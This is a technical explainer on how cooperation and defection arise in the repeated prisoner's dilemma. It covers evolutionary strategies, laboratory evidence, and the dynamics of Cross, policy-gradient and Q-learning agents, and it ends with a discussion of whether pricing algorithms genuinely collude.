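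A player using a *generous* zero-determinant strategy accepts the larger part of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, rather than claiming the larger part of the surplus. For example, cooperating with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD makes the player's shortfall from 3 twice the opponent's. ALLD earns 1.89 against this player, who earns 0.78. But two generous players who open with cooperation earn 3 each, so a defector among them earns less than they do.

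*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generous strategies can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations. In the example, a generous player earns 1.4 against an extortioner, who earns 2.2. In a population of two, they play only each other, so the extortioner has the higher fitness. In a larger population, generous players also meet each other and earn 3. Under the weak-selection condition of Nowak and colleagues, selection favours generous players replacing extortioners in populations of four or more, and replacing ALLD in populations of more than seven.

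Selection on the full set of strategies also disproportionately favoured the generous ones, which outperformed win-stay, lose-shift in some conditions. Extortion is therefore a poor strategy to pass on in a large population, but it can still succeed against an opponent who adapts in a fixed pair, where the extortioner is compared only with that opponent.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can reproduce a game of uncertain length by ending it with some probability after each round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers on such experiments with people. The data included 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects, across 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Subjects played many matches with changing partners, so they could learn about the population they were in.

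To compare payoff tables, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale each one so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers remain: the gain g from defecting on a cooperator, and the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector. The conventional payoffs give g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2. Their main predictor is the size of the basin of attraction of ALLD against grim trigger, which they call SizeBAD:

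(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

The share of grim trigger above which it earns more than ALLD is set to 1 if cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat earn the same totals against ALLD and against themselves, so at the conventional payoffs both have the familiar threshold of 1/(2n − 3), where n is the number of rounds.

The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match, depending on whether cooperation could be an equilibrium and whether it was risk dominant.

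| Match | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Cooperation may survive where a cooperative equilibrium exists, but about half the experienced subjects still defected in such games. Risk dominance predicts cooperation a little better, and the size of ALLD's basin of attraction explains much of the remaining variation. When δ was 0.875 and g and ℓ were both 1/3, the basin was about 0.05 and 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. With δ = 0.95, g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, the basin was about 0.10 and 60% cooperated. With δ = 0.8, g = 1.17 and ℓ = 0.83, the basin was 0.23 and 44% cooperated. With δ = 0.875 and ℓ = 3.5, cooperation was risk dominant, but the basin was 0.35 and only about a third of subjects cooperated.

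When cooperation was risk dominant, a basin smaller by 0.1 went with a cooperation rate about 11 percentage points higher by the fifteenth match. When it was not, the size of the basin had no reliable effect. This fits the idea that people are unsure what the other player will do and weigh the risk, but it does not show that they calculate basins. The data also cannot separate the effect of basin size from that of a simpler index, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two are almost perfectly correlated across the experiments.

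Schaefer objects that SizeBAD measures the width of a basin but not its depth. He divides the drop from the ridge to the cooperative valley by the drop to the defecting one, and predicts that cooperation will emerge among people when this ratio approaches δ/(1 − δ). The ratio was a good indicator in the same laboratory data. At the conventional payoffs, though, it crosses his threshold at about 2.6 expected rounds, compared with 2.5 for risk dominance, so those payoffs would be a poor choice for deciding between the two measures.

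Subjects' behavior changed with experience much as a population model would suggest. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous match had lasted fifteen rounds instead of five. Early luck could therefore push a group near the edge of a basin of attraction toward cooperation or defection. Experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s gave each subject a single match, so they missed most of the effect of experience. With g and ℓ both at 0.5, the pooled data predict that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

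People's strategies fit the simulations less well. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared 17 sets of estimates, some inferred from choices and others from strategies that subjects wrote down. ALLD, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority in 15 of the 17. Few subjects cooperated unconditionally, and win-stay, lose-shift was never common. One likely reason is that these experiments imposed no errors and subjects saw each other's moves exactly, so being able to recover from a mistake helped little. The matches were also fairly short, averaging about three rounds in the pooled data, and win-stay, lose-shift needs a longer future than grim trigger does to deter a permanent defector.

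## How to predict what independent learners do in the one-round game

The people in those experiments could respond to a defection because they saw what their partner had done in the previous round. The learners in this section play the one-round game thousands of times against the same partner, but each sees only its own payoffs and does not base its next move on earlier moves. It carries only a probability of cooperating, or an estimate of each action's payoff, from one round to the next. Several simple learning rules lead such learners to defect, as one would expect, since defecting always earns more and they cannot threaten each other. But Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, can produce cooperation that lasts for millions of rounds.

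### Cross learning and the replicator equation

John Cross proposed one of the simplest learning rules in 1973. The learner cooperates with probability p, and after each round it makes the action it just took more likely, in proportion to the payoff. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If r is the payoff and α the learning rate, p rises by αr(1 − p) after cooperating and falls by αrp after defecting. Because any positive payoff reinforces the action taken, even the 0.2 from mutual defection makes defecting more likely.

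Take two learners who each cooperate with probability 0.5, and let α be 0.1. The four outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | First learner's payoff | Change in its p |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | −0.05 |
| DD | 0.2 | −0.01 |

The average change is −0.0075. In general, let u_C and u_D be the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting against the current partner. The learner cooperates with probability p and then gains αu_C(1 − p) on average. It defects with probability 1 − p and then loses αu_D p. Its expected change is therefore

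αp(1 − p)(u_C − u_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, with a probability in place of a population share. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the expected change in p at the conventional payoffs is −αp(1 − p)(1 + q)/5, which is negative whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

The average change in p doesn't determine where an actual learner goes, because each round also moves p by chance. In 1997, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that as the steps get smaller and the rounds correspondingly more frequent, the random movements cancel out and the learners' path converges to the replicator equation with one population for each player. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners with α = 0.001, the paths followed the equation closely. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (Tuyls and Parsons, 2007) plots the equation's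 direction of movement for the prisoner's dilemma, and every arrow leads towards mutual defection.

Chance affects the outcome more when the learners take large steps. Cross's original rule has α = 1, and two such learners who start at p = 0.5 have about a 12% chance of both cooperating in every round. Each mutual cooperation pushes both probabilities closer to 1, and soon neither learner defects often enough to learn that defecting gives a higher payoff. At α = 0.1, the chance that both cooperate in every round is about three in a billion.

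### Softmax policy gradient

*Policy gradient* methods, which underlie much of modern reinforcement learning, adjust a learner's behaviour in the direction that raises its expected payoff. The usual version keeps a score for each action and uses the *softmax* function to make each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. With two actions, equal scores give probabilities of 0.5 each, and a gap of 2 between the scores gives about 0.88 and 0.12.

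Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared this method with an older algorithm called Hedge, which simply adds each action's payoff to its score. With small steps, Hedge follows the replicator equation. Policy gradient instead changes an action's score by the action's payoff advantage over the learner's average, multiplied by the probability of taking that action. With two actions, this gives

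dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(u_C − u_D),

which is the replicator rate multiplied by 2p(1 − p). The extra factor is always positive, so the learner still moves towards defection. But the factor is 1/2 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.02 at p = 0.99, so the learner moves very slowly when it is already nearly certain of its action.

If both learners start at p = 0.99 with the conventional payoffs, they take about 28 units of time to reach p = 0.5 and about 80 to reach p = 0.01 under policy gradient, compared with 2.5 and 6.6 under the replicator equation. An experimenter who starts policy-gradient learners near full cooperation and stops early could easily mistake slow change for stable cooperation.

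The delay does more harm when the best action changes. Hennes and colleagues tested both algorithms in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge's total shortfall against the best fixed action stayed nearly constant as they lengthened the game, while policy gradient's grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, policy gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Their fix, Neural Replicator Dynamics, leaves out the part of the gradient that passes through the softmax function, which removes the extra factor.

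### Softmax Q-learning and its rest point

A *Q-learner* estimates the long-run value of each action. When it takes action a and receives payoff r, it updates that action's estimate by

Q_a ← Q_a + α(r + δ max Q − Q_a),

where max Q is its higher estimate and δ is the discount factor, which papers on Q-learning usually write as γ. The other estimate stays as it was. Under softmax exploration, the learner cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^((Q_D − Q_C)/τ)). The *temperature* τ controls how random its choices are: a high τ makes them nearly even, and a low τ makes the learner almost always take the action with the higher estimate.

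Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived an equation for softmax Q-learning in 2003. With two actions, it becomes

dp/dt = αp(1 − p)[(u_C − u_D)/τ + ln((1 − p)/p)].

The first term in the brackets is the replicator term divided by the temperature. The second is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when p is above it, so it always pushes the learner towards choosing at random. The two terms balance at the conventional payoffs when

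p = 1/(1 + e^((1 + q)/τ)).

At τ = 1, two identical learners balance at p = q ≈ 0.227. Substituting q = 0.227 into the right-hand side gives 1/(1 + e^1.227) ≈ 1/4.41 ≈ 0.227, which confirms this. No other pair of probabilities satisfies both learners' equations.

| Temperature τ | Cooperation at the rest point | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
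| 10 | 46% | 2.18 |

According to *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024), the rest points of these dynamics are *quantal response equilibria*, in which each player responds to the others' behaviour with softmax probabilities instead of a strict best reply. These equilibria approach Nash equilibria as τ falls to zero and an even mixture of all actions as τ grows.

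Learners that cooperate 23% of the time do so because of random exploration, though a payoff chart could suggest reciprocity because they earn more than mutual defectors. Either learner would raise its average from 1.63 to 1.91 by always defecting. Replacing the partner with a fixed strategy tests for reciprocity directly. At τ = 1, the rest-point formula gives a cooperation rate of about 12% against ALLC and 27% against ALLD. The learner cooperates more with the defector because defecting gains only 1 against a defector but 2 against a cooperator. In the donation game the gain is the same in both cases, so the learner would cooperate at the same rate with any partner.

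Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the temperature, so at τ = 1 it would lower the learners' cooperation rate from 23% to 10%. A cooperation rate for softmax learners is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the payoffs and the temperature.

### Updating only the action taken

The 2003 equation assumes that both estimates change in every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it took, so it revises its estimate of a rarely used action very slowly. Michael Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010. They changed the algorithm to fit the equation by scaling each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the action taken, and called the result frequency-adjusted Q-learning.

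*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) keeps the original algorithm and changes the equation. The model multiplies each estimate's expected update by the probability of taking the corresponding action. The two learners' four estimates then no longer move together, so the model has to track all four instead of two cooperation probabilities. The paper uses the conventional payoffs with α = 0.01 and τ = 1.

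They also ran the actual algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.8 and starting estimates centred on zero. In one run, the learners began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, but cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds. One learner then defected almost always while the other cooperated about 27% of the time, and eventually both began to oscillate permanently. A pair starting at 0.5 and 0.48 went straight to this lopsided phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. These are single runs of a random process, so the times vary, but the older equation predicts that both pairs settle within a few hundred rounds.

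A rough calculation shows why the cooperation lasts so long. Steady mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, and defecting on a cooperator would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. Suppose a learner's estimate for cooperating has reached 15 while its estimate for defecting is still 3. It defects with probability about e⁻¹², or once in 163,000 rounds, and each defection raises its estimate for defecting by only 0.14. Even if the partner keeps cooperating, that estimate takes about 1.3 million rounds to catch up with the estimate for cooperating.

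The starting estimates therefore matter. When Goll and colleagues centred them on 25, the highest long-run value any learner could obtain, the false cooperation never appeared. With estimates that high, the first payoffs lower the estimate for whichever action the learner takes, so the less-used action keeps a higher estimate and the learner soon tries it.

The discount factor also matters, even though these learners' actions have no later consequences. If both estimates changed every round, the term δ max Q would raise them equally and cancel out of their difference, but in the real algorithm the more frequent action receives this term more often. Goll and colleagues found that the rest point stays at 0.227 whatever the discount factor, but at τ = 1 it is stable only when the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that value, any pair whose cooperation probabilities differ even slightly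 ends in a cycle. One learner's estimates lag behind the other's changes, and by the time they catch up, the other has changed again.

Perfectly matched learners avoid the cycle but may take a very long time to reach the rest point. In the deterministic model with a discount factor of 0.8, a pair starting at 0.9 each cooperates for more than two million rounds before falling to 0.227. Goll and colleagues give the total wait as 40 million rounds in a figure caption but four billion in their text. Either way, the cooperation would last longer than most experiments.

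### Epsilon-greedy learners that fall into step

Many Q-learners use *ε-greedy* exploration instead of softmax. The learner takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. With two actions, it takes the lower-rated one with probability ε/2, however far apart the estimates are.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied such learners in a game about a shared investment. Each player has 2 dollars and can put them into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g, so defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating. In their simulations, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the learners settled on defection only when g was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time,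 with short, irregular spells of defection.

The cause is feedback between the two learners' estimates, which Banchio and Mantegazza call *spontaneous coupling*. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting, gets a higher payoff, and raises its estimate for defecting. Eventually one learner's estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and it begins to defect regularly. Its partner now gets a low payoff from cooperating, so the partner soon defects too. Both then update their estimates for defecting almost every round, and these fall quickly towards the low value of mutual defection. They rarely update their estimates for cooperating, which remain close to the value of mutual cooperation. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both return to it.

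The cooperation depends on both learners making the same estimation error at nearly the same time. Against a partner with a fixed strategy, each would learn to defect. Neither learner remembers any moves, so neither is punishing the other.

To find when this happens, Banchio and Mantegazza took the limit of small, frequent updates and assumed that both learners start with identical estimates. If ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), the learners end in defection from every starting point. If ε is smaller, the starting estimates determine whether they end in defection or in a cooperative state, where each learner's estimates for the two actions are equal and both learners switch rapidly between the actions. The table applies their formulas.

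| g | Gain from defecting | ε above which only defection survives | Share of time cooperation is preferred in the cooperative state, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | None: no such state |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

With the conventional payoffs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.35 for ε and a share of about 94% at ε = 0.1. Learners that start with different estimates behave chaotically under many settings, though Banchio and Mantegazza observed that they hover around a similar state.

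The effect depends on learners updating their estimates more slowly for rarely used actions than for common ones. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners who update both estimates at the same speed avoid these cycles and learn to play only undominated strategies, which here means defecting. A market designer can get this result by telling each algorithm what its other action would have earned.

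Their analysis holds ε fixed while the steps become small. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, instead holds the learning rate fixed and lets exploration fade towards zero. It finds that ε-greedy learners always spend almost all their time defecting in the very long run. The argument resembles counting mutations in a population. At the conventional payoffs, suppose both learners estimate 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. A learner who tries cooperating alone gets 0, which leaves its estimate unchanged, so leaving this state requires both to experiment at once, with a probability of order ε². From mutual cooperation, one learner experimenting alone is enough to raise its estimate for defecting, and this has a probability of order ε. As ε shrinks, movement towards defection becomes far more likely than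 movement away from it.

Softmax exploration changes the comparison, because an experiment becomes exponentially rarer as the gap between the estimates grows. Leaving mutual defection takes two simultaneous experiments, each across a gap of P − S. Leaving mutual cooperation takes one experiment across a gap of up to R − P. If the learning rate is high enough for a single joint experiment to make cooperating look at least as good as defecting, Dolgopolov's condition for cooperation is

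2(P − S) < R − P.

At the conventional payoffs, both sides equal 2. For learning rates of at least 1/3 this is a tie, so both outcomes can persist. Slower learners need several joint experiments and end in defection. If R were 4 instead of 3, learners with α above about 0.13 would end in cooperation. For any payoffs, a low enough learning rate in either learner leads to defection.

This condition does not depend on the temptation payoff T, whereas a higher T makes cooperation harder to sustain as an equilibrium of the repeated game. Experimenters can therefore tell the two kinds of cooperation apart by changing T and seeing whether the outcome changes.

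The results for ε-greedy learners are compatible. Cooperation can last a long time when the step size is small and ε is moderate, yet its share of an infinitely long run can still shrink to zero as ε does. Any real system has a fixed step size, a fixed exploration rate and a finite lifetime, so neither the small-step limit nor the small-ε limit alone predicts its behaviour.

### A procedure for making predictions

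1. **Write down the exact learning rule.** Include the step size, the form of exploration, the discount factor and the starting estimates, and note which quantities the learner updates after each round. Two programs that both go by the name Q-learning can differ on this last point.

2. **Calculate the expected update.** Multiply each possible change by the probability of the outcome that causes it, and add up the results. Track every number the learners store. Two Q-learners have four estimates, and describing them by two cooperation probabilities is safe only if both estimates change at the same speed.

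3. **Find the rest points by setting the expected updates to zero.** For ε-greedy learners, also check the boundary where an agent's two estimates are equal. Its behaviour jumps there, and the cooperative state of Banchio and Mantegazza lies on that boundary.

4. **Test each rest point by moving the learners slightly away from it.** For the 2003 softmax equation at τ = 1, a small disturbance shrinks along every direction, at rates of 0.82α and 1.18α per round. With α = 0.01, the slower part falls by a factor of e in about 120 rounds. Repeat the test on the full set of estimates, since the same rest point is unstable for ordinary Q-learners whose discount factor exceeds 0.75.

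5. **Simulate the actual algorithm at the step size it will use.** Try many random seeds and both high and low starting estimates. Plot the estimates as well as the actions, because a learner's behaviour can look constant while its estimate for an unused action is still creeping upwards. If the learners cooperate, replace one of them with ALLC and then with ALLD, and let the other continue learning. An ε-greedy learner of the kind described here will learn to defect against both.

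## What Q-learners that remember the last round settle on

An ε-greedy learner without memory learns to defect against any fixed partner, because nothing it does can change the partner's next move. If both learners can see the last round, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did. Q-learning can then discover retaliation, and cooperation can be an equilibrium instead of a side effect of slow updating.

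### The learners and their strategies

The learner's *state* is the pair of moves from the last round, with its own move first: CC, CD, DC or DD. It keeps one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, so it stores eight numbers. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives payoff r and arrives in state s′. In the version that Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study, it then updates one estimate:

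Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)r + δ max Q(s′, ·)].

The factor 1 − δ keeps the estimates on the scale of a single round's payoff, between S and T. For example, suppose δ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and a learner in state CC has estimates of 2.8 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If both players cooperate again, the target is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.82, and the estimate for cooperating rises to 2.802.

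In each state, the learner prefers the move with the higher estimate. With two moves in each of four states, a learner has 16 deterministic strategies, so two learners have 16 × 16 = 256 strategy profiles. Each learner explores ε-greedily, so it makes the move it doesn't prefer with probability ε/2.

### Why only three strategies can be symmetric equilibria

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, modeled two learners who take turns learning a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. A strategy is a symmetric equilibrium of this process if it is the best reply to itself after every possible last round. They checked all 16 strategies and found three symmetric equilibria: ALLD, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

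A shorter argument gives the same answer. The value of a move depends on what the partner does this round and on the state that the two moves create. The last round matters only because it determines the partner's move this round, so a best reply must choose the same move in any two states that lead the partner to do the same thing.

Tit-for-tat breaks this rule. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates after both CC and CD, because the learner cooperated in both cases, but a learner playing tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD. This is also why tit-for-tat fails subgame perfection. The same problem rules out all eight strategies that respond differently to CD and DC, except at special payoffs where two moves are equally good.

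In the other eight strategies, two copies always make the same move. Whenever the learner cooperates, its partner does too, so cooperating with a cooperator must be worth more than exploiting it. This requires the partner to cooperate after CC and defect after the learner has exploited it. Only grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift do both. ALLD also survives, because its partner never cooperates.

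ALLD is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are equilibria only if δ exceeds their thresholds for a game without errors, which at the conventional payoffs are 1/2 for grim trigger and 1 for win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium because exploration keeps taking the learners into every state, so they also learn what to do after a defection. If two learners start at tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9 and take turns learning, the first learns to cooperate always, the second then learns to defect always, and the first then learns to defect always too.

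### Which equilibrium lasts longest

If exploration never stops, the learners do not settle permanently on any profile. Occasionally a run of unusual payoffs reverses the order of two estimates and changes a strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer ask what share of the time the learners spend in each profile. They prove that when the learning rate α is small enough, the learners keep returning to every profile made up of best replies. They conjecture that the time shares settle at the same values wherever the learners start. At δ = 0.75, the proof covers no α above about 0.00005. Their evidence for rates of 0.1 to 0.2 comes from simulations.

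To predict the time shares, they look at how hard each equilibrium is to leave. A learner leaves when, in some state, it comes to rate the other move above the one the equilibrium prescribes. This is most likely in the state where its estimates for the two moves are closest, so they treat the equilibrium with the larger gap in that state as the more stable. They compare ALLD with win-stay, lose-shift, which is the only one of the three equilibria that keeps cooperation going when players explore.

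At ALLD the gap is the same in every state. Leaving out a factor of 1 − δ that both equilibria share, it is

(1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R).

At win-stay, lose-shift the smallest gap occurs after CC and DD, where the learner should cooperate. It is

δ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)] − (1 − ε/2)(T − R) − (ε/2)(P − S).

The first term is the benefit of having a cooperative partner in the next round, and the other two are what the learner gives up now. Setting the two gaps equal gives the critical discount factor, above which the rule predicts that win-stay, lose-shift prevails:

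δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

With T = 1, R = 0.75, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, δᶜ is 0.7 / (0.9 × 1.135), or about 0.69. At δ = 0.75 the smallest gap is 0.141 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.108 for ALLD. At δ = 0.65 the gap for win-stay, lose-shift falls to 0.089, so ALLD should prevail, even though win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium. More exploration makes cooperation harder, raising δᶜ from 0.54 without exploration to 0.90 at ε = 0.2.

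| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ exceeds | It should prevail over ALLD when δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.75, 0.1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 1.31, so never |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1.31, so never | 2.02, so never |

All entries are for ε = 0.1. At the conventional payoffs, the rule predicts defection at every discount factor. The middle row differs from the evolutionary result of Imhof and colleagues, in which win-stay, lose-shift wins at payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their population can leave ALLD through tit-for-tat, which is never an equilibrium for these Q-learners.

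As ε approaches 0 and δ approaches 1, the rule's condition becomes 2R + S > T + 2P. This is the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be risk dominant against ALLD when payoffs are long-run averages. In the donation game, it means b > 3c. The rule thus extends risk dominance to learners that discount future payoffs and explore.

The same calculation explains why Meylahn and Schäfer almost never saw grim trigger. After a defection, a grim-trigger player has some reason to cooperate, because its partner may explore at the same moment and restore mutual cooperation. This makes the gap in value between its two moves smaller than at ALLD. At the conventional payoffs, with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap is 0.54 for grim trigger and 1.05 for ALLD.

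### How well the rule predicts

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate, with T = 1 and S = 0. They ran each combination for 200 million rounds from each of ten sets of starting estimates. These included very high and very low values, the values belonging to each equilibrium, and five random sets.

They counted cooperation as dominant if the learners spent more time in cooperative profiles than in ALLD and grim trigger. The cooperative profiles were ALLC, win-stay-lose-shift, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Counting the last one as cooperative is generous, because two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

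The rule's macro F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of the rule's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that it correctly predicted. The macro score is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. A perfect rule scores 1, and always predicting defection scores at most 0.5.

The rule predicts when learners escape defection better than it predicts how much they cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer also classified the runs by the moves themselves, and the score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection filled at least half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, one player exploits the other in many rounds, and the two take each role equally often. Exploration also limits how often a cooperative pair can cooperate. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both cooperate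 in about 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2.

For a given δ and ε, the rule predicts a straight boundary between cooperation and defection on a chart of R against P, but the boundary in the simulations is a curve that bends further from that line as δ rises. The rule is also less accurate at low learning and exploration rates. It scored 0.85 with α and ε both at 0.05, and 0.82 with both at 0.025. In that range, the learners' starting estimates still affected their behaviour after 200 million rounds, so a rule about long-run behaviour is unlikely to fit well.

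### How random fluctuations help learners leave defection

A stable cooperative equilibrium is of little use if learners rarely find it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied whether the equilibrium is stable separately from whether learners find it. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning uses the higher of the next state's value estimates, while Expected SARSA averages them according to how often the learner picks each action, exploration included. They set R = 1 and P = 0, with either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

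The first test removed all randomness from the updates by giving the learners, in effect, infinitely many observations before each one. From random starting estimates and with δ = 0.99, at most 40 to 50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only if α and ε were below about 0.1. Learners that switched straight to a best reply at each step reached it from at most 1 in 64 starting points.

Then they let the learners update from finite batches of observations, which reintroduces randomness. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, more than 80% of 1,000 pairs ended at win-stay, lose-shift. The shares at ALLD and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share at win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggested that win-stay, lose-shift is the hardest of the three to leave. Meylahn and Schäfer's rule is consistent with this. Although they derived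 it for Q-learning, it gives critical discount factors of about 0.90 and 0.64 for the two payoff tables at ε = 0.1, both below 0.99.

Larger batches make each update more accurate, so they leave less noise to push learners out of defection. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, calculate that the noise is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. They tested this in a one-round stag hunt with pairs that began by defecting, and pairs with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner. Even so, Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners reached high cooperation in about 100,000 rounds, while learners that updated after every round needed about a million.

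### Stability thresholds for exploring learners

Geng and colleagues also derived exact stability conditions for learners that explore at a constant rate in the repeated donation game. Stable here means that small disturbances to the estimates die out. ALLD is always stable, and tit-for-tat and ALLC never are. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if ε < 1 − c/b and

δ > c / {(1 − ε)[b(1 − ε) − c]}.

Grim trigger has an upper limit as well as a lower one:

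2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < δ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)].

A very patient learner no longer plays grim trigger, because cooperating after mutual defection becomes worthwhile given the chance that its partner explores at the same moment. Barfuss and Meylahn's conditions for grim trigger also include an upper limit on patience.

Putting the donation payoffs into Meylahn and Schäfer's gap for win-stay, lose-shift gives Geng and colleagues' threshold exactly. The gap at ALLD is c, so the critical discount factor in the donation game is exactly twice the discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift first becomes stable. The table shows both discount factors for ε = 0.1.

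| b/c | Grim trigger is stable when δ is | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable when δ exceeds | It should prevail over ALLD when δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.58 | never | never |
| 3 | 0.39 to 0.97 | 0.65 | never |
| 4 | 0.29 to 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.23 to 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.12 to 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Geng and colleagues' simulations fit these predictions. With b = 5, c = 1, δ = 0.999 and batches of 64, learners that began by always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

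The three papers agree on the main points, although they use different algorithms and payoffs. Defection is always stable. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy of this kind that sustains cooperation when learners explore, and it does so only if they are patient and explore fairly rarely. Since Meylahn worked on two of the papers, Geng and colleagues' derivation is the most independent check.

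### Pricing algorithms

Two firms that each choose a high or a low price play a prisoner's dilemma if the low price earns each firm more whatever its rival does. If they cooperate, both keep prices high and their customers pay more. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as an outcome in which the agents earn more than in the one-round equilibrium and a third party, such as the customers here, is worse off than in that equilibrium.

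In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learners setting prices learned to keep them above the competitive level by punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) uses a typical model of this kind, with two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round. Each learner therefore has 225 states and 3,375 estimates. The learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, and exploration declines to zero.

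The evidence for punishment comes from a *forced-deviation test*. The experimenter waits until the learners' behaviour has settled, forces one of them to cut its price, and then lets both follow their learned strategies. The result looks like reward and punishment if the rival cuts its price in response, prices later return to the high level, and the deviator earns less than it would have by not deviating. Calvano and colleagues later called such collusion genuine, partly because it also depended on the discount factor, as it should if the threat of future losses sustains it. They contrasted it with spurious high prices that come from optimistic starting estimates.

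Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) trace the apparent collusion to vanishing exploration. Once learners stop exploring, they no longer correct their mistakes, and their strategies can freeze before they are best replies to each other. Memory makes this worse because a learner must reach an unusual state and then try the unusual move there. When two learners play win-stay, lose-shift, each does this after its own defection in roughly ε²/4 of rounds, which is once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1 but once in 4 million at ε = 0.001. An apparent policy of punishment may therefore reflect an estimate that the learner never had the chance to revise.

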